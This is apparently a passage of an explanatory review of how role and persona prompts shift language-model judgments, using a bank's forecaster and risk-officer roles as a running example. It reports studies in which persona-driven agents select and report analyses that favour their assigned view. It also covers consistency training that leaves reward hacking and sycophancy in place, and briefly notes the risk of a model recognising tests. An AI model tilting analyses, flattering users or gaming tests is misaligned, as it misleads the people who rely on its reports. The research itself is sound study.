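In some systems, one role also makes the final decision. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a spinal surgery department with seven AI agents and gave it 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The agents reported each case and assessed its risks once, and the researchers reused those statements word for word in every run. Only the prompts for the meeting's chair and deputy chair changed. The chair either had no persona or was consultative, autocratic or avoidant, and it ruled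 on each case three times.

| Chair | Decided to operate now | Cases where all three runs agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

Some clinical systems treat agreement between repeated runs as a sign of reliability, and by that standard the autocratic and avoidant chairs look best. But a chair that almost always gives the same ruling will agree with itself whatever the case. The autocratic chair decided to operate now in 56 of 60 runs and ordered more tests in the other 4. If it had made those rulings at random, three runs would have agreed with probability

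(56/60)³ + (4/60)³ = 0.81

The actual figure was 85%, hardly better than chance. The chair without a persona agreed with itself less often, but exceeded chance by 25 points. The two strong personas had replaced noise with bias. Because the study had no independent standard for the right treatment, bias here means a shift in one direction away from the rulings of the chair without a persona.

In one case, a 75-year-old man had trouble walking, a narrowed spinal canal, and signs of excess fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona reached a different conclusion in each of three runs, which would have warned a doctor that the case was difficult. The autocratic chair chose the same operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors performed that operation, but his walking kept getting worse, and they later drained the fluid.

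The autocratic chair's instructions told it to rule quickly and reject certain objections, so part of the result comes from the model following those instructions. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote personas that described only personality traits, without mentioning treatment or procedure. The autocratic chair then operated at once in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%, so more than half of each effect remained. Replacing the model behind the chair and deputy had less effect than changing the persona, though this comparison used only ten cases and two models.

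The chairs may have differed more in how they weighed delay against risk than in what they believed. Every chair kept surgery as the plan in at least 88% of its rulings, and the personas mostly changed whether it happened before or after further tests. But the avoidant chair judged that surgery was indicated in only 53% of its rulings, compared with 93% for the chair without a persona, so the persona seems to have changed its medical judgment too. Job titles may affect decisions less than temperaments do. Bai and colleagues cite a study in which specialist roles changed GPT-5's language on a simulated cancer panel but not its decisions.

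In both experiments, answers changed on real documents, but neither experiment followed a deployed system. Harm to actual investors or patients can only be inferred from these experiments and from the research on the specific ways role differences could cause harm.

### Picking the role that gives the wanted answer

A loan manager who chooses the model's role to suit herself can get a respectable report supporting either approval or refusal. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) showed how respectable such reports can look in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave AI agents a survey dataset and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They gave half the agents a persona that favoured immigration and the other half one that opposed it, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report.

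The agents that favoured immigration tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while the others tended to report that it lowers support. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views on the same data. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports. Of 40 sampled reports, 31 received approval from at least two of the three human experts on a panel.

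The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round of modelling. They diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. One analysis cost about $1.68, so a person could run twenty from each group for $67 and publish only the one that suited them best.

Belief alone had less effect in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), which covered nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets. Agents urged to hunt for supporting results accepted the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. Most of that gap came from the instruction to hunt, and describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. The agents in the immigration study may have been easier to sway because they had to try 100 models and pick one, which gave their beliefs many chances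 to affect the result.

Neither study observed a person choosing a role to get a convenient answer, but both show that it would be easy to do and that a reviewer who sees only the final report would often miss it. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts along with the data and code. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. The bank could do something similar by running a file many times under all its approved roles. If only 3 of 100 answers were 0.45 or higher, a reviewer would have reason to ask why the manager had relied on an answer of 0.45.

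### Misreading a number from another role

If the agent that sets the bank's interest rates mistakes the risk officer's cautious 0.45 for an unadjusted estimate and adds the same 50% margin again, it will base the rate on a default probability of 0.675. That is more than twice the forecaster's 0.30, even though each agent followed its instructions.

Numbers can also lose information without any deliberate caution. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, describe two common distortions with one formula. Let p be the speaker's real estimate, taking everything it has heard into account, and q the number the previous speaker gave. The speaker reports

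r = 0.5 + c(p − 0.5) + λ(q − 0.5)

c is above 1 for an overconfident speaker and below 1 for an underconfident one. A positive λ means that the speaker leans towards the previous answer. Suppose the forecaster says 0.30, and the risk officer, after considering this, would put the probability at 0.40. If c is 1 and λ is 0.5, the risk officer reports 0.5 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.30. The bank sees that the two reports agree, but doesn't learn that the risk officer's own estimate was 0.40.

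Someone with records of earlier reports and outcomes can learn the distortion and reverse it. Shi and colleagues tried this with pairs of language model agents solving a maze, each seeing only half the map. For three of the four models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than naming the next move. A correction learned from 100 other mazes at least doubled the success rate for all four. For GPT-5.4-nano, however, a simple rule against moves that were rarely right worked about as well as the correction. The agents also had the same role and differed only in what they could see, so the experiment shows only that agents can misuse each other's probabilities.

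Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, argue that calibration matters more when another agent receives the answer than when a person does, because the agent acts on the reported confidence automatically. They found that changing one agent's reported confidence affected the next agent's decisions. *LProp* (2026) warns that if an agent leaves its confidence out, later agents may treat a tentative judgment as a reliable premise.

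Words are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), 19 models assigned numbers to 11 expressions of probability, and the numbers tended to be higher than those people assign. The gap was widest for "possible". If a loan officer writes that a default is "possible", a model that reads the note may therefore infer a higher probability than the officer intended.

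A change to one role can also affect agents that never read its prompt. In *Decision-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Persona-Driven Multi-Agent Systems in O-RAN*, Nezami, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) built a five-agent system to manage a mobile phone network and tested 486 combinations of personas. Changing one agent's persona moved the whole system's score by between −0.74% and +6.21%. These effects were small and mostly beneficial, but some changes that helped one agent made half of the system's components worse.

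### Testing one role and deploying another

A developer who tests one role at a time, as Andrews suggests, could easily report a pass in the forecaster role as "the model is coherent". A buyer who then deploys the model as a risk officer would be relying on that claim even though nobody had tested the model in that role.

A similar problem can arise with tests that cover several roles. Asaad and colleagues classify Gemma 4 31B as one of the safest models for neutral scores because its evidence score hardly moved across the four roles in their main comparison. But their full results also include a credit analyst, the role a lender would most likely use. On shared passages, the model scored filings 0.17 higher as a credit analyst than as a neutral analyst, by far its largest shift in any role. A bank that chose the model for its stability in the main comparison would not have gotten that stability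 in credit analysis.

### Giving people different odds on the same facts

If different roles serve different customers, two people with the same file can get different decisions, and a riskier applicant can even be approved over a safer one. Suppose the bank refuses any loan with an estimated default probability above 0.28. Ann's true risk is 0.20, but the risk officer role handles her application and estimates 0.30. Ben's true risk is 0.25, and the forecaster role handles his application and estimates the risk correctly. The bank refuses Ann and lends to Ben, the riskier borrower.

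Customers may not know a role was involved. Many assistants remember their users, and Asaad and colleagues warn that two people could receive different "neutral" readings of the same document because the system has stored different profiles of them. On DeepSeek, a profile of a cautious user moved the neutral score by about 0.06 on average, which would change only borderline decisions. But the effect remaining after the remedies was two to four times as large for companies worth less than $10 billion as for those worth more than $50 billion. Small companies probably file less standard reports, and models have probably read less about them. If the pattern carries over to lending, roles would most affect applicants with unusual files. None of these studies measured whether any group of real customers gets worse odds for this reason, so the unfairness is only inferred from the audits.

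### Counting one opinion several times

A bank might run a file past a forecaster, a risk officer and an auditor, and feel reassured when all three say the borrower will repay. Suppose each role is right 70% of the time on such questions, and that repayment and default seem equally likely beforehand. If their errors were independent, the probability that all three were right would be

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93

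If the roles always make the same mistakes, the probability is still 0.70, and the extra roles have added nothing except confidence.

Roles that share a model are somewhere between these extremes. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three GPT-5.5 agents (a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert) judge whether a text supported a claim. The roles' errors were strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the expert. Ji also rewrote the role prompts several times, but 49 of 120 test items were judged wrongly under every version. A second round of debate mostly repeated the arguments of the first. Even answers given with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right only about 58% of the time.

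The panel did better than a smaller model judging alone on some datasets and worse on others. It did slightly worse than a reasoning model judging alone on all three datasets where Ji compared them.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a sense of how much using different models helps. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 between models of one family, and 0.47 between models of different families. If n estimates are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

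n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. As a rough guide, five answers from one model are then worth 1.3 independent ones, and five from different families are worth 1.7. Different models do better, but five votes are still worth far fewer than five. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of over 350 models in which, when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

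A second role can still be useful if a better model fills it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* describes an experiment in which a team improved when a stronger model checked a weaker one's plan and got worse when the two swapped roles. Giving all three roles to one model brought no gain. The harm from shared errors has better experimental support than most of the others, because researchers have measured these errors directly. It is less clear how often organisations mistake the resulting agreement for independent confirmation.

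### What enforced agreement can destroy

The bank could avoid many of these problems by forcing its roles to give one number, but it would then lose any benefit of a second opinion. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* compared expert and lay personas at judging which stories were alike. The experts generally did worse individually, but their majority vote was more accurate. Their errors were less correlated (0.39, compared with 0.46 for the lay personas), so voting corrected individual mistakes more often. A developer who kept only the most accurate persona, or made the others copy it, would have had a worse system.

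*More Is Not More* (2026) reports that personas that discuss a question come to frame it the same way, without being asked to agree. This loss of variety is another reason for the bank to collect the roles' estimates separately.

Requiring roles to agree also spreads errors. Suppose the forecaster overlooks a missed payment and estimates 0.30, while the risk officer notices it and estimates 0.45. If the bank requires both to report the forecaster's number, the error affects the interest rate, the loan limit and the bank's reserves, and no conflicting estimate remains. If many banks use the same model, the error could recur at all of them. So far, this wider risk is inferred from shared errors in experiments, and these studies did not observe it directly.

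Disagreement between roles can also warn that a case is hard. In the story comparisons, the personas disagreed more on the harder items, just as the chair without a persona wavered over the man with fluid on his brain. If the bank needs one number for a decision, it can still keep the original 0.30 and 0.45 on file and have a person read any application where the roles differ that much.

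## Why do roles disagree, and can they be made to agree?

After reading the same file, the bank's forecaster put a borrower's chance of default at 0.30 and its risk officer put it at 0.45. A theorem that Dragonevskiy proved in September 2026 gives the bank a reason to doubt that waiting for a model trained on more text would remove the gap. Even a model that predicted its training text perfectly would give the same statement different probabilities in different contexts if the people who wrote the text disagreed about it and the context hinted at which of them was writing.

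### Two authors and a perfect predictor

Suppose half of the texts about a statement φ come from author 1, who always asserts it, and half from author 2, who always denies it. Both sometimes write formally and sometimes casually, but author 1 prefers the formal style and author 2 the casual one:

P(formal given author 1) = P(casual given author 2) = (1 + ρ) / 2

Here ρ is the correlation between style and author. When ρ is 0, the style gives no information about the author, and when ρ is 1, it identifies the author. When ρ is 0.4, author 1 writes formally 70% of the time and author 2 does so 30% of the time.

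Now suppose a model is reading a formal text and has reached the point where the author will either assert or deny φ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this is author 1 is

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

The model should therefore expect an assertion with probability 0.7. In a casual text, the same calculation gives 0.3.

Ordinary training pushes a model toward exactly these numbers. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. In formal texts, a model that gives φ a probability of q has an average loss of

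−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is smallest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.611. A model that gave 0.5 in both styles would be consistent, but its loss would be higher, at 0.693. More text or a larger model would only bring the answers closer to 0.7 and 0.3.

The answers within each style are coherent. The formal probabilities of φ and its negation, for example, are 0.7 and 0.3, which sum to 1. But a bettor can buy a ticket on φ for 0.3 in the casual style and sell one for 0.7 in the formal style. The tickets cancel, and the bettor keeps 0.4, which is ρ. The theorem's profit is per share, meaning one ticket bought and one sold. Dragonevskiy's training experiments use profit per unit of total stake, which is half as large because the bettor trades two tickets, so a price gap of 0.4 appears there as 0.2.

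The same arithmetic could produce the bank's numbers. Suppose the texts about borrowers like this one come from optimists, who put the chance of default at 0.20, and pessimists, who put it at 0.55. If pessimists wrote two sevenths of the forecasters' texts and five sevenths of the risk officers' texts, the model's average answers would be

forecaster: 5/7 × 0.20 + 2/7 × 0.55 = 0.30

risk officer: 2/7 × 0.20 + 5/7 × 0.55 = 0.45

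The gap of 0.15 is the difference between the two kinds of author (0.35) multiplied by how far the job title shifts the mix (3/7). If either factor is zero, there is no gap. This could be one reason expert personas hardly changed GPT-4o's economic forecasts, since economists with different job titles may publish nearly the same numbers.

The theorem is about a model that only predicts text, and it treats the model's probability of asserting φ as its credence in φ. Assistants have had further training, some of which rewards true answers whatever the style of the question. The theorem doesn't show how much of the gap remains after that training.

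### Is it a mistake to use the context?

One objection is that the model has done nothing wrong, because style in the training text is evidence about the author and a model that ignored it would be a worse Bayesian. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that the situation changes when people use the model. A user who asks a question formally is not one of the two authors, and the user's choice of style carries no information about φ. The deployer knows this, although the training loss doesn't reflect it, and can therefore declare the two styles equivalent, which brings them under the law of one price. On this account, the fault is a mismatch between the model's training task, predicting text, and its use in answering questions.

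It is less clear whether roles qualify. Dragonevskiy's experiments varied the language of the question, the answer format and an irrelevant preamble, but never the role. Andrews faults a model for contradicting itself when the same problem is described in two ways, but doubts that its answers should agree across roles.

A role instruction can be a request to predict what a certain kind of author would say, as with Napoleon at Waterloo. But in the bank's case, a loan manager who asks the risk officer for the chance of default wants to know about the borrower, not how risk officers write. The deployer can declare the two roles equivalent for that question and still let them differ on whether to flag the loan. The declaration therefore has to specify the kind of question as well as the pair of roles, whereas a declaration that two languages are equivalent can usually apply to all questions.

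### Training against a bettor

Before training anything, Dragonevskiy tested whether the models were inconsistent enough to justify the project. The plan, written in advance, was to close the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 in every model, and it was below 0.05 in all four. Dragonevskiy accepted that inconsistency within a format was too small to pursue, but went on to study the larger gaps between formats, which the median had not captured. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, a quarter of the statements allowed a profit above 0.25, which means the two formats' probabilities differed by more than 0.5. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 13% of the statements did.

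The 7B model's errors were concentrated in a few subjects. It was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but on mountain heights and river lengths, its median profit from negations and paraphrases was between 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5.

This is weak support for the theorem. Authors rarely disagree about the length of a river, so the gap seems more likely to arise because the model hasn't learned the answer and is biased toward "yes" in one format than because its training texts conflict. Dragonevskiy also notes that matching a pattern to a theorem afterwards doesn't test the theorem. A better test would be to train models on artificial texts with several values of ρ and check whether the gap grows with ρ.

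Some gaps between roles may also come from how the probabilities are measured. Dragonevskiy had to discard the first run because one of the Cyrillic letters offered as an answer matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the answers. A test that compares roles using first-token probabilities could have a similar error.

The next experiment added the bettor's profit to the training loss:

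loss = task loss + λ × guaranteed profit

The task loss rewards correct answers to factual questions, and λ sets the weight on the profit. If a statement gets probability p_1 in one format and p_2 in the other, the profit is |p_1 − p_2| / 2. For the theorem, which got 0.7 and 0.3, that is 0.2. If a statement gets p and its negation gets q in the same format, the profit is |p + q − 1| / 2.

Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B four times with this loss added to the task loss and four times with the task loss alone. On new statements, the bettor's median profit from negations was 0.003 with the added loss and 0.331 without it. The average profit between formats was 0.043 with it and 0.094 without it, but the runs varied too much for this difference to meet the criterion set in advance.

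Half of the runs with the added term collapsed, meaning the answers became consistent but no longer reflected the facts. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse: answers of 0.5 to everything, and extreme answers that were consistent with each other but had little relation to the truth.

The remedy was a third term, μ(p − t)², for statements whose truth is known. Here t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and μ sets the weight of the term. With ten runs per version, the results were:

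| Terms in the loss | Median profit from negations | Average profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Task and accuracy | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Task, accuracy and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The full version met every criterion set in advance, but it barely met the one for stability, as two of the ten runs fell short. It answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for the task loss alone, so improving consistency did not reduce accuracy. The accuracy term alone did not narrow the gap between formats, which is the paper's best evidence that agreement between contexts needs its own term in the loss.

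At 7B parameters, the profit from negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but the profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, narrowly missing the required halving. One of the four runs collapsed to 51% on factual questions. In a later trial, halving λ or raising μ from 0.5 to 0.8 prevented the collapse, but each setting had only two runs. On Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, the full loss cut the profit between formats from 0.125 to 0.061.

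A developer could apply this method to roles by replacing the two formats with the forecaster and the risk officer. Apparently, no published experiment has done this. The accuracy term would still work for defaults, because the bank can set t to 1 for past borrowers who defaulted and 0 for those who repaid. The squared error is smallest on average when p matches the actual default rate. Without the accuracy term, the two roles could agree on 0.5 for every borrower.

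### Repairing answers without training

An easier remedy is to leave the model unchanged and replace its answers with the nearest coherent set. Dragonevskiy tried this on the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on statements paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases.

This fall can happen even when the repair improves the Brier score. Suppose a statement is true and the model gives it a probability of 0.60 in one wording and 0.10 in another. Moving both to 0.35 reduces the total squared error from 0.97 to 0.845, but the first answer was on the right side of 0.5 and now neither is. A bank that sets interest rates from the probabilities might gain from the repair, while one that only asks whether default is more likely than not could lose.

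Both answers might be wrong for a reason that someone could look up. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that looks for such reasons. Ten agents research a question separately, and each gives a probability. Another language model, the supervisor, reads their reasoning, lists their disagreements, and searches the news for facts that might settle them. It then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise averages the agents' ten probabilities.

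The table compares several ways of combining forecasts on one set of questions (lower scores are better).

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Supervisor weighs the ten without searching | 0.1168 |
| Average of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches, and changes the average only if confident | 0.1125 |

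A supervisor that only read the forecasts did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. Adding search made it slightly better than the average.

The ten agents had the same task but happened to find different information, and a search can settle that kind of disagreement. The bank's roles read the same file, but a supervisor could still discover that the risk officer noticed a missed payment that the forecaster overlooked. If both had noticed everything and weighed it differently, a search would not help, and the system would fall back on the average of 0.375.

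Alur and colleagues also found that the forecasts were too close to 0.5. They corrected this by multiplying the log-odds by about 1.73, which improved the average forecast's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than the supervisor produced. But the correction can make coherent answers incoherent. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for three exclusive outcomes become about 0.08, 0.19 and 0.50, which add up to only 0.77. If the bank applied the correction to each role separately, the gap between its roles would also widen from 0.15 to about 0.23. The bank should therefore check for coherence and agreement after any such correction.

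### Averaging and new evidence

If each role's probability estimates are coherent, their averages are coherent too, but only until the bank learns something. Let E be the event that the borrower loses its largest customer, and H the event that the borrower defaults.

| | P(E) | P(H given E) | P(E and H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Role B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

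The bottom row is inconsistent. If the bank averages the roles before it learns whether E happened, its conditional probability has to be

P(H given E) = 0.29 / 0.5 = 0.58

If it waits until the customer has gone, each role updates first, and the bank averages 0.5 and 0.9 to get 0.70. The two cases differ only in the order of the steps.

A bettor who knows that the bank will average again can profit from this with the same kind of bets as in the Mars rover example. The bettor buys a default ticket for 0.58, with a refund if the customer stays. If the customer leaves, the bettor sells the ticket back for 0.70 and gains 0.12. To gain if the customer stays as well, the bettor buys 0.12 of a ticket on the customer staying, at 0.5 per ticket. This side bet gains 0.06 if the customer stays and loses 0.06 if the customer leaves. The bettor therefore makes 0.06 either way, although both roles were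 coherent throughout.

The two averages differ because the customer's departure is also evidence about the roles. Role A thought it likely and role B did not, so after the event role A deserves more weight. If the roles start with equal weights, Bayes' rule changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, and the bank gets

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

This matches the average taken beforehand. A bank that averages its roles' probabilities should therefore record the earlier ones and update the weights, instead of weighting the roles equally each time.

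Another method is to multiply the roles' probabilities for each outcome, take the square root, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With equal weights, this gives P(H given E) = 0.75 whether the bank combines the roles before or after learning E. But unlike with plain averaging, the result depends on how finely the bank divides the outcomes. The combined probability that the customer will leave is 0.50 if the bank asks only that question, but 0.47 if it divides "the customer leaves" into cases with and without default. Statisticians call such methods opinion pooling. Dragonevskiy cites work on it by Madansky and by Genest and Zidek for the point that averaging before new evidence arrives can give a different result from averaging afterward.

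### Training for consistency in general

Penalising a bettor's profit is one case of a broader proposal. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many faults of language models are invisible in any single answer, so developers should train on the relations between answers. In their framework, a score φ is 0 if a set of answers is consistent and −1 if it isn't, and training maximises

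usual training objective + λ × average φ

For probabilities, Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the linear program that finds the largest sure profit. It gives an exact score for a whole batch of answers, which a second model acting as judge could not give.

For users with different values, Pres and colleagues propose that answers should agree within a declared group but may differ between groups where the groups' principles require it. The bank could apply this idea by putting both roles in one group for questions about the borrower and in separate groups for questions about what to do. Its reports could then separate the neutral estimate from the personalised recommendation.

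They also warn that a model might become consistent by being too cautious to say anything it could contradict. As in the experiments on collapse, they propose to keep rewarding useful answers too. A more philosophical worry is that strong pressure for consistency across many contexts could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognise when someone is testing it. Pres and colleagues think this calls for monitoring but isn't a reason to abandon the proposal. If a model did form such a picture, training for agreement would also be helping to create the single agent that tests of coherence assume.

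*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe its own behaviour more accurately. The model learned to simulate flips of 100 named coins with different chances of heads, but the researchers told it the chances for only 50. They then rewarded it for stating chances that predicted its own flips on 40 of the others. On the remaining ten coins, the fit between its stated chances and its flips (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. The same approach might teach a model acting as a risk officer to report accurately that it raises every estimate by half. A reader could then recover 0.30 from 0.45 without the two roles having to give the same number.

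Consistency training can also preserve a fault that all the answers share. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to 108 models that they had deliberately given a fault. The methods usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored), but more often increased sycophancy (habitually agreeing with the user). Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy.

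Their explanation is that pressure for agreement removes faults that come and go and strengthens those that stay the same across prompts. But much of the improvement also appeared when they trained a model on its own answers without selecting the consistent ones. None of the methods compared roles. Still, if the forecaster and the risk officer both lean toward what the loan manager hopes to hear, there is no reason to expect that training them to agree would remove that lean.

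### Separating what people say from what is true

The two authors in the theorem cause a problem because the model learns φ from sentences that assert it, without a separate record of whether φ is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI that distinguishes between someone asserting a statement and the statement being true. The research organisation LawZero is developing it.

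Before training, the system would convert ordinary text into records of who said what, with the source and date. It would record a claim from the Flat Earth Society as the fact that the society made the claim. It would treat only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts about the world. For every recorded claim, the system must also consider whether the claim is true, a hidden variable that may explain why someone made it. The Predictor, which answers questions, learns to estimate the probability of such hidden variables from all the evidence.

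In the theorem's example, the training data would then contain "author 1 asserted φ" and "author 2 denied φ". Suppose author 1 is right about such matters 80% of the time and author 2 is right 60% of the time, with independent errors, and φ had a probability of 0.5 beforehand. After both have spoken, its probability is

0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

Style can still help identify an author, and so affect how much weight a claim gets. But the style of the user's question isn't used in the calculation. The Predictor could also give 0.7 as the probability that a formal text asserts φ, because that is a different question.

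Roles would become part of the question in the same way. "The borrower will default within a year" and "a risk officer who read this file would put the chance at 0.45 or more" are different statements, so the Predictor could give them different probabilities without contradicting itself. A bank that wanted a risk officer's view could ask for it, and the answer would not be confused with the system's own estimate.

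This is still a design, because Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion of text must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all text consists of people's claims, so the Predictor would have few confirmed facts from which to learn what "is true" means in, say, commercial lending. Bengio and colleagues treat its ability to generalise from those facts as an assumption that needs testing. If the Predictor failed to generalise, "φ is true" might mean little more than "people usually say φ", and the disagreements among the people who wrote the text would return.

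The design is also meant to make the Predictor's direct answer agree with the answer it gets by averaging over possible explanations suggested by a second component, the Explainer. The best two models in Potash's test came close to this kind of agreement without being trained for it, though that test did not compare roles.

The bank could not add Scientist AI to its current model, because the design calls for training a Predictor from scratch. But Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could fine-tune an existing language model on converted text and compare it with the original. Asking each model to answer questions about the same borrowers, once as a forecaster and once as a risk officer, would show whether training on converted text narrows the gap between the two roles' estimates.
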